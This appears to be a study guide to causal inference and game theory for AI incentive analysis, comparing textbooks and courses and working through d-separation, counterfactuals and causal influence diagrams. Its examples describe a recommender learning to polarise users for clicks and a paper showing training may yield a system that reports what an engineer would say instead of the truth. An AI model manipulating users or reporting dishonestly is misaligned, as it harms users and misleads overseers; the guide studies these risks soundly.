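# Learning causal models and game theory for AI safety research: textbooks, courses and software

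## What must a researcher know to analyse an AI system's incentives?

Incentive analysis is a branch of AI safety research that studies what a training setup gives an AI system reason to do. An analyst draws the setup as a graph of causes and effects, marks the system's choices and the quantity that training rewards, and works out what the system could influence, observe or respond to in order to score higher. The method draws on causal inference, which studies the effects of changing one part of a process, and game theory, which studies decision-makers whose results depend on one another's choices. Much of the work comes from the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members include researchers at Google DeepMind and Oxford. Since 2019, its papers have applied the same few tools to manipulation, deception, fairness and human control of AI.

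The usual example is a content recommender. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that chooses which posts to show a user in order to get clicks. Its designers want it to match posts to the user's interests, but they don't want it to show polarising material to make the user's opinions, and therefore their clicks, easier to predict. A researcher would want to know whether the algorithm has an incentive to change its users' opinions.

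An analyst can identify possible incentives by tracing the arrows in a causal graph. Posts affect a user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so a path runs from the algorithm's choice of posts, through the user's opinions, to its reward. Changing opinions could therefore be a means to more clicks, which it could not be if either arrow were missing. The analyst can work this out without knowing how easily posts sway people, but the graph does not show how strong the incentive is. Everitt and colleagues concede that their results cannot compare the strength of two incentives, that the analyst must already know what causes what, and that causal relations that change over time are awkward to draw. They think the need for prior causal knowledge is less of a problem in AI than elsewhere, because many of the arrows follow from the designers' own choices.

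Researchers have to run a real learning algorithm to see whether it finds such a route. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) ran Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, on a population of simulated users. The algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, so that later ones matching their new opinions would succeed more often. The simulation tested only one algorithm on one small invented population. The graph applies to every system with the same structure, but it shows only that such a system could find the route.

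### The basic terms

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a Python library of the same name, represents the recommender as a DAG with five variables: the user's original opinions (O), the algorithm's model of the user (M), the posts it shows (P), the user's opinions after seeing them (I, for influenced) and clicks (C). Six arrows join them: O → M, O → I, M → P, P → I, I → C and P → C. Opinions appear twice, before and after the posts, so that a graph without loops can represent a process that feeds back on itself.

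A Bayesian network is a DAG together with a probability distribution for each variable given its parents, the variables whose arrows point into it. Multiplying these gives the probability of any combination of values. For the recommender,

Pr(o, m, p, i, c) = Pr(o) Pr(m | o) Pr(p | m) Pr(i | o, p) Pr(c | i, p).

If each variable has two values, an unrestricted distribution over the five takes 31 numbers, and this network takes 13. The saving comes entirely from the missing arrows. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than a present one because it rules out a direct effect, while a present arrow only allows for one.

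An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside and cuts the arrows into it. An editor who puts the same political post in front of every user carries out do(P = political). This removes the arrow M → P from the network and the factor Pr(p | m) from the product above. Interventions make sense only if the arrows stand for causes, in which case the network is a causal Bayesian network. A softer kind of intervention changes a variable's distribution instead of fixing its value. Machine learning researchers call the result distribution shift. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI weather reporter whose temperature readings averaged 10°C in training and which then receives reports from hotter countries, where they average 20°C.

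A structural causal model (SCM) goes one step further: each variable is a function of its parents and a noise term, so that all the randomness sits in the noise. Take an invented recommender with three variables. Half the users are politically engaged and half are not. The recommender shows political posts to the engaged users and other posts to the rest. The noise term behind the click is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the user clicks if it falls below a threshold:

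| | Political post | Other post |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged user | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unengaged user | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the observed data, 80% of users who saw a political post clicked, since all of them were engaged. The intervention do(P = political) shows everyone a political post, so the click rate is the average of 80% and 40%, which is 60%.

A counterfactual asks what would have happened in a particular case had a variable been different. Suppose a user saw a political post and clicked. Would she have clicked on some other post? *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard three-step procedure, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first step, abduction, updates the noise given what happened, so we know that she is engaged and that her random number was below 0.8. The second step, action, sets the post to the other kind. The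 third step, prediction, finds the probability that she clicks. She clicks if her number was below 0.2, which has probability 0.2/0.8, or 25%. The figure for engaged users in general is 20%. Hers is higher because her click is evidence that she clicks readily.

The 25% depends on the model's functions as well as its probabilities. If a separate, independent random number governed each kind of post, every click rate above would stay the same, but the counterfactual would drop to 20%. Even a randomised experiment could not distinguish the two models if it showed each user one post and recorded whether they clicked. This matters because some definitions of incentives, including the one that covers the recommender's influence on opinions, are counterfactual.

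None of these models contains a decision-maker. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023), a set of tutorial slides, adds one to an example about a lawn sprinkler. In the causal Bayesian network, the sprinkler comes on with a certain probability given the rain. The next diagram replaces that probability with the words "agent decides". The result is an influence diagram, a DAG whose nodes are chance events, decisions and utilities. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it chooses. In the recommender diagram, P is the decision and C is the utility. The arrow M → P means that the algorithm sees its model of the user, and the lack of an arrow O → P means that it does not see the user's true opinions.

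A causal influence diagram (CID) is an influence diagram whose arrows represent causation, so it can be used to analyse interventions. In an ordinary influence diagram, the arrow between the user's original opinions (O) and the model (M) could point either way, because the two are correlated. In a CID it must point from O to M, because changing the user's opinions changes the data the model is built from, but editing the model doesn't change the user's original opinions.

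A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for everything the agent might observe, such as "show political posts whenever the model marks the user as engaged". Papers on influence diagrams usually call it a policy, as in reinforcement learning. Choosing a strategy supplies the only distribution missing from the diagram, which turns the diagram back into an ordinary Bayesian network.

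When there are several agents, the best strategy for each depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Fox and colleagues use, two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and two years each if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets three years. Confessing saves a prisoner a year whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess, although both would prefer joint silence. Other games have more than one equilibrium. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) works through a deterrence game with two equilibria in which neither side randomises. In one, the defender is committed to retaliate and the adversary holds back. In the other, the defender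 is bluffing and the adversary attacks.

A CID is enough to analyse the recommender, but *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that a CID models a single agent in an otherwise random environment, whereas a deployed system deals with people and other AI systems, whose decisions affect how well it does. The usual remedy is a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), which divides decisions and utilities among several agents.

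### d-separation

d-separation is a rule for reading off a DAG which variables must be independent once certain others are known. It is the piece of technique that the rest of the subject leans on most heavily. The idea is that information travels along paths between variables, whichever way the arrows point, and that each variable in the middle of a path either lets it through or stops it. What it does depends on how the arrows meet there.

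In a chain such as O → M → P, knowing the first variable can help predict the last only if the middle one is unknown. Original opinions (O) affect posts (P) only through the algorithm's model of the user (M), so an observer who already knows what the model contains learns nothing more about the posts from the opinions.

In a fork, such as M ← O → I, the middle variable is a common cause. The algorithm's model (M) and the user's later opinions (I) are correlated because both depend on the user's original opinions (O). Knowing O blocks this path as well.

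A collider works the other way round. In O → I ← P, O and P both cause I, and the path between them is blocked until we learn I or something downstream of it. If a user ends up with strong political views and the recommender showed her nothing political, she probably held those views to begin with, because ruling out one cause makes the other more likely.

A path is blocked if at least one variable on it blocks it. Two variables are d-separated, given a set of known variables, if every path between them is blocked. A researcher applies the rule by listing the paths and checking them one at a time. The recommender graph has three paths between original opinions and posts, and the table shows whether each is blocked as the set of known variables changes.

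| Known | O → M → P | O → I ← P | O → I → C ← P | O and P d-separated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | open | blocked at I | blocked at C | no |
| M | blocked at M | blocked at I | blocked at C | yes |
| M and I | blocked at M | open | blocked at I | no |
| M and C | blocked at M | open | open | no |

The row for M alone matches common sense, since the algorithm has no information about the user except its model. The last row is more likely to lead to mistakes in practice. C lies downstream of I, so knowing C opens the collider at I as well as the one at C. A researcher who studies only the posts that users clicked on has fixed C without meaning to. Among users whom the model describes identically, she may find that posts and original opinions are associated, and may wrongly conclude that the recommender has access to information it never received.

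DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears*, a web page adapted from Pearl's book *Causality*, teaches the rule on graphs where the reader can click a variable to mark it as known. One exercise is a good test of whether the reader has understood the collider rule. The reader must find the smallest set of variables that separates x from y in the graph x → r → s → t ← u → v → y. Knowing both r and v separates them, but the smallest set is the empty set, because the collider at t already blocks the only path.

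If two variables are d-separated, they are independent in every distribution that fits the graph. Otherwise, as Hammond and colleagues put it, they are dependent in at least one such distribution, though not necessarily in the one at hand. This is why results in incentive analysis are stated with "could". For instance, to find out whether the recommender might benefit from observing M, an analyst checks whether M is d-separated from clicks given the posts. It is not, because the path M ← O → I → C stays open, so observing M is useful in at least one model with this graph.

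### Eight tasks that make up working fluency

A researcher has learned enough of this material for working fluency if he or she can do all eight of the tasks below without help. We chose this standard for this comparison, and it does not come from a course or professional body.

1. Read independences off a graph of about five variables, as in the table above.
2. Compute an intervention and a counterfactual in a small SCM by hand, and explain why the two differ.
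3. Draw a CID of a training setup, starting from a description or from the code.
4. Apply the incentive criteria, which are tests on the graph alone that say whether some model with that graph gives the agent a certain incentive.
5. Solve a small game, including one in which a player moves after seeing what another has done.
6. Find which decisions depend on which in a multi-agent influence diagram.
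7. Check the result in code.
8. Follow a proof in a current paper.

The tasks vary widely in difficulty, and tasks 3, 6 and 8 are the hardest. Tasks 1, 2 and 5 have right answers, which a textbook can include. Task 4 is nearly mechanical once the graph exists, and for task 7 the PyCID library needs little more than a list of arrows and the names of the decision and utility nodes.

Drawing the diagram takes judgement. Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with a Markov decision process, the description of states, actions, rewards and transitions that reinforcement learning uses, and convert it into a CID. The state records the user's recent clicks but not the interests behind them. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender treats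 them as being in the same state, yet Alice is more likely to click on the next article, which is about federal politics. The fix is to add a variable for the user's hidden interests, which affects the next state and which earlier recommendations can affect. Without it, the diagram contains no opinions for the algorithm to change, so a test for an incentive to change them will be negative whether or not the incentive exists.

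Details of the training pipeline can also change the graph. One proposed fix for the recommender rewards it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that whether this removes the incentive depends on how the engineers obtained that model. Textbook exercises don't prepare a reader for this because they supply the graph.

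Task 6 is to determine whether an agent can choose its best strategy without knowing another agent's strategy. In an example from Fox and colleagues, two driverless taxis choose in turn whether to wait at an expensive hotel or a cheap one. The second taxi sees where the first has stopped and needs to know nothing else about it, so the second taxi's strategy can be worked out separately. The first taxi still has to anticipate the second. In a job-market example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system then sees the worker's education but not their temperament. The hiring system needs to know the worker's strategy, because a degree is evidence of temperament only if hard-working and lazy workers choose differently. Both examples have an arrow from the first decision to the second, but the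 job-market example also has a hidden common cause, temperament, which affects both the worker's choice and the firm's payoff.

The formal test for this dependence is another d-separation query. The researcher adds a parent to the other agent's decision to represent that agent's strategy, then checks whether the new node is d-separated from the first agent's utility given what the first agent knows and does. In the job market, the hiring system observes education, which is a collider between temperament and the worker's strategy. Someone with a weak understanding of colliders will therefore get task 6 wrong, even if they know game theory well. The same test shows which parts of a game can be solved separately, and subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter form of Nash equilibrium, depends on that division.

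### What a current proof demands

The paper by Friedl and colleagues is a convenient yardstick for task 8 because it is recent and uses CIDs throughout. It is about training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. Its main theorem is that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all of that feedback is correct.

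Suppose a system learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, and the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples. The system could report what is true of the code, as far as it can tell, or it could report what the engineer would say. Both strategies earn the same reward on every training distribution, so a method based only on reward cannot favour either. On a distribution outside training, where the code contains bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, the strategies give different answers, and training may have produced either one. The theorem shows that dishonesty may result, not that it will, and it leaves room for methods that examine the system's internals instead of only its answers.

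To follow this, a reader needs to know what a CID is, how to treat a distribution shift as an intervention, and what it means for a strategy to be optimal under each shift. The appendix covers these ideas in five consecutive definitions, of Bayesian network, intervention, CID, policy and optimality. They will be a reminder for a reader who can do tasks 2 and 3, but anyone else has to learn five new ideas before the proofs begin. Some of the paper's other results require more background because they use technical conditions from an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt on when a capable agent must have learned the causal structure of its environment. The main argument doesn't use Nash equilibrium, so someone who wants to read only papers of this type could put off tasks 5 and 6, but someone who studies interacting systems could not.

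### What machine learning researchers bring and lack

A machine learning researcher usually already knows probability, Python and some reinforcement learning, and this background helps in analysing incentives. Expected utility is another name for expected reward, and a strategy is a policy. Everitt and colleagues note that diagrams with a single decision can model supervised learning, contextual bandits and the choice of a policy in a Markov decision process. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also connects the fields by rewriting the multi-armed bandit, one of the first problems a reinforcement learning student meets, as an SCM with its own causal diagram.

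People who build neural networks usually lack practice with d-separation, counterfactuals and equilibria. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from what authors choose to explain. Everitt and colleagues, writing for an AI conference, define SCMs, interventions and d-separation in full but assume readers already know about expectations. Hammond and colleagues say they assume basic familiarity with graphical models and game theory, then spend about six pages reviewing both. Vonk and colleagues cite three studies which found that researchers often avoid causal and game-theoretic models because they find them hard to understand and implement. That finding is about researchers in general, so it only loosely supports the claim about people who build neural networks.

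The gap in game theory is probably the easier one to overlook. The Causal Incentives Working Group's recommended background reading includes three books on causality, all written or co-written by Pearl, and a longer selection on AI safety, but no game theory text. A newcomer who reads the whole list will still have to find the material for tasks 5 and 6 elsewhere.

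## Which causality book should come first?

The Causal Incentives Working Group lists its three recommended causality books from easiest to hardest. The first is *The Book of Why* by Pearl and Mackenzie (2018), a popular account with little mathematics. The second is *Causal Inference in Statistics* by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), a short textbook usually called the Primer. The third is Pearl's *Causality* (2000), the most detailed. The group considers chapters 1, 3 and 7 of *Causality* the most important.

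Most machine learning researchers should start with the Primer. It is the only one of the three books with exercises, and it covers the first two of the eight tasks (reading independences off a graph, and computing interventions and counterfactuals by hand). One chapter of *The Book of Why* is enough, and most of *Causality* can wait until a paper requires it. None of the three teaches the incentive criteria, so task 4 requires other material.

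### What *The Book of Why* and the Primer teach

Pearl has posted the first chapter of *The Book of Why* free on his university website. It introduces the "ladder of causation", whose rungs are questions about what an observation tells us, what an action would do, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. The chapter illustrates the differences with a firing squad. A court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, two soldiers fire and the prisoner dies. The soldiers fire only on the signal, and either shot alone would kill him.

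If we see soldier A fire, we can infer that soldier B fired too, because the captain must have given the signal. But if A decides on his own to fire, we learn nothing about B from his shot. A's decision is an intervention, which cuts the arrow from the captain to A. The question on the top rung is whether the dead prisoner would have lived if A had refused to shoot. He would not have, because his death shows that the captain gave the signal, so B would have shot him anyway.

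A reader who follows this has the right intuitions but cannot yet calculate anything. *The Book of Why* runs to about 430 pages, much of it history. Someone who knows reinforcement learning can get the same ladder from a single table in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, which uses driving examples. Supervised and unsupervised learning are on the bottom rung. Whether braking hard will prevent an accident is a question about an intervention, and whether braking hard did prevent one is a counterfactual question. The next part of the paper introduces structural causal models, interventions and causal diagrams with many examples, so this reader could skip *The Book of Why*.

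The Primer's four chapters cover basic probability and graphs, graphical models, interventions, and counterfactuals. The book opens with Simpson's paradox, in which an association that holds in a whole population reverses in every subgroup. In its example, 700 patients had access to a drug and half chose to take it.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
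| Women | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Everyone | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

The drug seems to help both men and women, but to harm people overall. This is because women recovered less often than men, with or without the drug, and were much more likely to take it. Sex is a common cause of treatment and recovery, so the bottom row mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of being a woman.

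To find the recovery rate if everyone took the drug, we weight the rate for each sex among those who took it by that sex's share of all 700 patients (51% men, 49% women). That gives 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73%, or about 83%. If nobody took it, the rate would be 0.51 × 87% + 0.49 × 69%, or about 78%. The drug works, provided that sex is the only common cause of taking it and recovering. The Primer calls this calculation the adjustment formula and derives it in chapter 3. The click rates of 80% and 60% in the invented recommender also differed because of a common cause, the user's interest in politics, which affected both the posts and the clicks.

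Wiley, the publisher, lists *Causal Inference in Statistics* at 156 pages and advertises questions at the end of each section. Hayden's 2016 review for the Mathematical Association of America gives 136 pages, probably because it leaves out the front matter. The main drawback for someone studying alone is the lack of answers. Pearl, Li and colleagues wrote a full solution manual, but only instructors can get it, and other readers get only a sample. They can still use DAGitty to check their answers on d-separation.

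### Chapters 1, 3 and 7 of *Causality*

The second edition of *Causality* (2009) has about 480 pages. In its preface, Pearl lists corrections and clarifications to all ten original chapters, along with summaries of newer work. The free extracts on Pearl's website come from the first edition, so they are good for sampling the book but not for checking a definition.

Chapter 1 covers probability, Bayesian networks, d-separation, causal Bayesian networks and structural causal models, which Pearl also calls functional causal models. It serves task 1 and most of task 2. It also helps with task 3, drawing a diagram of a training setup, because the analyst has to know exactly what an arrow or a missing arrow means. The Primer covers roughly the same material in its first two chapters, but Pearl moves much faster and expects readers to follow an abstract argument without many examples.

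Chapter 3 is about identification, the problem of working out an intervention's effect from data collected without intervening. Its best-known tool is the back-door criterion, a test of whether a set of measured variables is enough for the adjustment formula. The set must not contain anything that the treatment affects, and it must block every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. In the drug example, the only such path is treatment ← sex → recovery, and adjusting for the patient's sex blocks it. Pearl then covers harder cases, where the common cause is unmeasured, and presents the do-calculus, three rules for turning expressions with interventions into expressions without them.

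Only the start of chapter 3 is necessary for task 2, since a researcher who has written down the whole model can compute any intervention directly. The rest of the chapter is more useful for task 8, following a proof. Each rule of the do-calculus requires deleting certain arrows from a graph and then testing for d-separation. Proofs about incentives often work similarly, by adding a node or removing an arrow and then checking which nodes are still connected.

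Chapter 7 formally defines a counterfactual and gives the three-step method for computing one. Pearl also gives the axioms for counterfactuals and compares his account with the philosopher David Lewis's, in which a counterfactual is true if it holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours. A researcher can skip the comparison with Lewis, but the definition and the method are essential to the second half of task 2. They also matter for task 4, because someone who can trace the arrows but does not understand the counterfactual definition behind a criterion may misreport the test's result.

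The group's selection leaves out chapter 4, on actions, plans and direct effects, which some readers will need. One of the group's papers is about path-specific objectives, which reward a system only for effects that travel along approved paths. A recommender might be rewarded for clicks that come from matching a user's interests but not for clicks that come from changing them. The direct-effects material covers how to separate an effect into the parts carried by different paths. None of the chapters helps with tasks 5, 6 or 7, which are about games and software.

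### A counterfactual in three steps

The method is easiest to see in a model with one equation, Y = 2X + U, in which U averages 0 and does not depend on X. Suppose X is the number of notifications an app sends a user in a day, Y is how many more times the user opens the app that day than an average user who gets no notifications, and U is the effect of everything else about that user and day. One user got one notification and has Y = 5. What would Y have been without it?

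1. Infer the noise. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, U must be 3. This user was keener than average that day.
2. Intervene. Set X to 0 and leave everything else alone, including U.
3. Predict. Y = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

The average of Y under do(X = 0) is 2 × 0 + 0 = 0. Without a notification, Y would be 3 for this user on this day, but its average over all users would be 0. A beginner who leaves out the first step will get 0 for both.

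In this model, the notification adds 2 to everyone's figure because the noise is additive. It raised this user's figure from 3 to 5 and would raise the average from 0 to 2. Computing the counterfactual therefore adds information about the user but not about the notification's effect.

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give an example in which the average effect differs from the counterfactual effect. Someone offers you $10,000 if you correctly predict a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. Each side wins half the time, so the average effect of switching from heads to tails is zero. But we know this coin landed tails. If you had guessed tails on the same flip, you would have won, so the counterfactual effect is $10,000. The noise here determines which guess wins, instead of adding the same amount to both outcomes.

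In both examples, the evidence reveals the exact value of the noise. Usually it only makes some values more likely than others. In chapter 7 of *Causality*, Pearl shows how to handle this case by returning to the firing squad, where soldier A is now nervous and may fire without a signal. In a version with invented numbers, the court orders the execution half the time, and A's nerves make him fire 10% of the time, whatever the court does. Given that the prisoner is dead, what is the chance that he would be alive if A had not fired?

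The prisoner dies in 55% of cases: 50% in which the court gave the order and 5% in which it did not but A fired anyway. Given that he is dead, the probability that there was no order is 5/55, or about 9%. If A had been stopped from firing, the prisoner would have survived only if there was no order, so the probability that he would have survived is also about 9%. If we stopped A from firing without knowing anything about the prisoner's fate, his chance of survival would be 50%.

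Wang and colleagues note that counterfactuals usually require stronger assumptions than interventions do, and that researchers often cannot test these assumptions. This is less of a problem for someone who invented the model, since its equations are true by definition, than for someone whose equations are meant to describe real users. An analyst who writes Y = 2X + U for a simulator can be certain of the 3, but applying the same figure to a person means assuming that a notification affects everybody equally.

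### Can a reader start with *Causality*?

Brady Neal, a machine learning researcher who has published short reviews of the main causality books, considers the Primer the best first book for the largest number of people. Neal recommends *Causality* only to people who want to become experts, and thinks it would be nearly unreadable for someone with no knowledge of structural causal models and no strong motivation to learn them. Neal also thinks online reviews of *Causality* are too harsh, probably because many of the reviewers have little interest in theory.

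A LessWrong reviewer of the Primer wrote that anyone who can read *Causality* and apply its results directly doesn't need the Primer. This doesn't really contradict Neal, since it applies only to people who can already manage the harder book, but it's hard to know whether you are one of them. The reviewer had read *Causality* four or five times and still had no idea how to apply it to a real problem, beyond a few toy examples. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that you can understand every page of a book without learning to use it. *Causality* has no exercises, so readers can't use it to check whether this has happened to them.

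The same reviewer thought the Primer was more likely to teach the skill, and praised its patient treatment of chains, forks and colliders. The reviewer complained that d-separation gets only a page of abstract discussion, that the chapter on counterfactuals adds little to Pearl's earlier work except a long example and some questions, and that the book has too many study questions. For someone who wants to pass the eight tasks, those questions are the best reason to buy the book. The thin treatment of d-separation is a more serious fault, so the reader should work through DAGitty's interactive page alongside the book.

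A machine learning researcher probably knows enough mathematics to start with *Causality*. In a comment on *Causality: a chapter-by-chapter review*, also on LessWrong, a doctoral student in statistics and economics recommended taking at least one course in probability and mathematical statistics first, but was unsure how much of the calculus Pearl requires. Most people who train neural networks already have that background. A sensible test, which takes an afternoon or two, is to read the parts of chapter 1 on d-separation and structural models, then try DAGitty's exercises and the nervous-soldier calculation with the book closed. Someone who gets them right can go straight on to chapters 3 and 7. The Primer is the better choice for anyone else.

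### Books and courses for people who write code

*Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) is for readers with a background in machine learning or statistics. The whole book is free, and its roughly 290 pages include exercises and code that readers can copy. Neal calls it fantastic for people who come from machine learning. It explains each topic for two variables before moving on to larger graphs, which is a good way to learn what an intervention does.

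Much of the book, however, is about causal discovery, which means learning the graph itself from data. This is hard with only two variables. If X and Y are correlated, X → Y and Y → X fit the data equally well, and there is no third variable whose independences could distinguish them. Peters and colleagues have spent a decade looking for other clues. One is that if Y is a function of X plus independent noise, writing X as a function of Y plus noise will usually leave noise that depends on Y. Incentive analysis seldom requires causal discovery, so a reader can read chapter 3, on models with two variables, and chapter 6, on models with more, and skip the chapters on learning. Those two chapters are the best free replacement for the Primer, although they demand more mathematics.

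*Causal AI* (Ness, 2025) teaches through Python, with libraries including DoWhy for causal inference and Pyro for probabilistic programming. At 520 pages, it's the longest book here. On its welcome page, Ness recalls that learning causal inference as a list of statistical methods felt endless, even with a doctorate in statistics, and that simulating hard ideas made them easier. The three-step example shows why simulation might help. To simulate do(X = 0), a programmer draws thousands of values of U, sets X to 0 each time and averages Y, which gives a result near 0. To simulate the counterfactual, the programmer has to keep the value of U that fits the observed user, and a program that draws a new value will visibly give the wrong answer.

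Ness expects some experience scripting data analyses and a knowledge of basic probability, which the book reviews. The reading list for the *Causal AI Book* on Ness's site includes tools for checking d-separation. But the book also covers topics such as fine-tuning language models, and its libraries are not made for influence diagrams. It therefore teaches good programming habits for task 7, but not the task itself.

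Neal also teaches a free *causal inference course*, which requires only basic probability. The autumn 2020 schedule has thirteen weeks of regular lectures, plus a break and a week with only a guest talk. Neal doesn't give a total number of hours, but if the lecture and reading take three hours a week, which is a guess, the course takes about 40 hours. Someone preparing for incentive analysis could take just the four weeks on graphical models, structural causal models, the do-calculus and counterfactuals, which would take about 12 hours. The accompanying textbook is a draft, and the course page still lists its counterfactuals chapter as "coming soon", so students have to rely on the video and slides for that topic.

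These resources overlap a great deal. For one unit on causal graphs and interventions, the Penn State study guide *Principles of Causal Inference* assigns chapter 3 of the Primer, chapter 3 of Neal's draft, and chapters 6 and 7 of *What If*, a textbook by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins. The overlap helps a student who needs a second explanation, but a reader in a hurry would do better to choose one. The next table compares the options.

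| Resource | Length | Level | Practice | Free? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Book of Why* | about 430 pages | general reader | none | chapter 1 | background only |
| Primer | 136 pages | beginner | questions after each section | chapter 1 | 1, 2 |
| *Causality*, second edition | about 480 pages | advanced | none | first-edition extracts | 1, 2, part of 8 |
| *Elements of Causal Inference* | about 290 pages | graduate | exercises and code | yes | 1, 2, part of 8 |
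| *What If* | about 310 pages | intermediate | code for its examples | yes | 1, interventions in 2 |
| *Causal AI* (Ness) | 520 pages | beginner to intermediate | Python throughout | short extract | 1, 2 |
| Neal's course | 13 weeks of lectures | beginner | short exercises in the text | yes | 1, 2 |

Published reading times are not much help in planning. The learning platform Skillsoft lists *Causal Inference in Statistics: A Primer* at 5 hours 12 minutes, and O'Reilly lists Ness's *Causal AI* at 17 hours 3 minutes. Both work out to about two minutes a page, which suggests that the platforms calculated them from the books' length. Two minutes is enough to read a page of the Primer, but not to answer the questions on it.

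Elias Bareinboim, a former student of Pearl's who runs a causality lab at Columbia University, is writing a textbook called *Causal Artificial Intelligence*, which is unrelated to Ness's similarly titled book. Bareinboim's book was apparently still unfinished in mid-2026. The publication list on his website, last updated on 15 June 2026, includes no textbook, though this is weak evidence because nearly everything on the list is a paper. Bareinboim and two co-authors also describe their paper *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* in places as part of a book, which is further evidence that the textbook was unfinished. For now, that paper is a reasonable substitute for the opening chapters. Bareinboim's autumn 2022 course at Columbia drew on *Causality*, *The Book of Why* and the Primer, which suggests that a newcomer loses little by starting with the older books.

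### What can wait, and when it cannot

Several people recommend *What If* as the most practical book on causality. Neal does, and so does the 2018 blog post *The most practical causal inference book I’ve read (is still a draft)*, whose author had found other books hard to apply at work. By "practical" they mean useful for estimating the effect of a treatment from data. For example, a doctor may want to estimate from hospital records how much a drug lengthens life, and most of *What If* explains how to make such estimates well. Current university courses have similar priorities. The Oxford lecture notes *Causal Inference* (2025) aim to prepare students for more advanced causal papers, and concentrate on methods including propensity scores, which estimate how likely each person was to get the treatment, and causal discovery.

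An incentive analyst can usually put this off. The incentive criteria use only the graph, so there is no effect to estimate, and the designers already know many of the arrows. The analyst can make up any numbers needed for an example.

Measuring how strong an incentive is in a real system requires estimation. Suppose a company wants to find out from its logs how much political posts change its users' opinions. Users who already cared about politics saw more of these posts, so the company has to adjust for prior interest, as in the drug example. This adjustment may be impossible. In the invented recommender of the previous section, every engaged user saw a political post and no unengaged user did. The logs therefore contain no information about how engaged users react to anything else, and collecting more of the same data won't help. This violates positivity, the condition that every kind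 of user has some chance of getting each treatment. Neal notes that *What If* is the only one of four leading causality books to cover positivity, although anyone who works with logs from a deterministic system will run into the problem quickly.

Users may also affect one another. Standard methods assume that one person's outcome doesn't depend on how others are treated. Wang and colleagues give vaccination as a case where this is false, because a person's risk depends on whether their neighbours are vaccinated. Political posts are similar, since people argue with their friends about what they read. If users who didn't see a post heard about it anyway, comparing them with users who did see it would understate its effect.

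Readers shouldn't put off learning causal discovery if they are unsure of the causal graph. Designers know how they set up the training process, but they may not know which features of the world a trained network responds to, or which of a user's habits cause others. Some theoretical work also depends on related ideas, including Richens and Everitt's theorem about agents that learn causal structure. A reader who wants to follow that proof should go back to the chapters of *Elements of Causal Inference* that others can skip.

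In *What If*, Hernán and Robins use a different notation, based on potential outcomes. For a job-training programme, Y(1) is how a person would fare with training and Y(0) is how they would fare without it, and we observe only one of the two. Wang and colleagues explain how to translate this into structural models and graphs. In the notification example, Y(1) is 2 + U and Y(0) is U, so the user with U = 3 has potential outcomes of 5 and 3. Reading their paper first is quicker than working out the translation from *Causality*, but it doesn't replace chapter 7 of that book, because it concentrates on interventions and mostly omits counterfactuals. The paper also covers only a single treatment at a single time. For a system that acts repeatedly and sees the results before acting again, it refers readers to *What If* and to Robins's earlier work on treatments that vary over time.

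## How much of Koller and Friedman's book is needed?

Pearl's books explain what happens when someone sets a variable, but they contain little about which value an agent would choose. Working that out requires utilities, decisions and a method for finding the best strategy. Koller and Friedman's *Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2009) covers all of these. A newcomer needs about 80 of its 1,231 pages, and someone who already knows d-separation needs about 46, nearly all from one chapter.

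In a 2011 review for *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, the computer scientist Simon Parsons ranked Koller and Friedman's book above every earlier book on the subject. The only problem he saw was its size, and he suspected most readers would struggle to find the parts they needed.

### The short path through the book

The book's first three parts cover representation (how a graph describes a probability distribution), inference (how to compute probabilities from it) and learning (how to fit it to data). A much shorter fourth part, on actions and decisions, covers causality (chapter 21), utilities (chapter 22) and structured decision problems (chapter 23).

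Inference and learning take up about 720 pages, and an incentive analyst can skip almost all of them. Incentive diagrams usually have only a handful of variables, so a computer can solve them without clever algorithms, and the analyst draws the graph instead of learning it from data. The page numbers in Koller and Friedman's table of contents give this short path:

| Chapter | Whole chapter | Sections that are enough |
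|---|---|---|
| 3, Bayesian networks | 58 pages | 3.1 to 3.3 (33 pages) |
| 22, utilities and decisions | 26 pages | 22.1 (5 pages) |
| 23, structured decision problems | 48 pages | 23.1 to 23.7 (41 pages) |
| Total | 132 pages | 79 pages |

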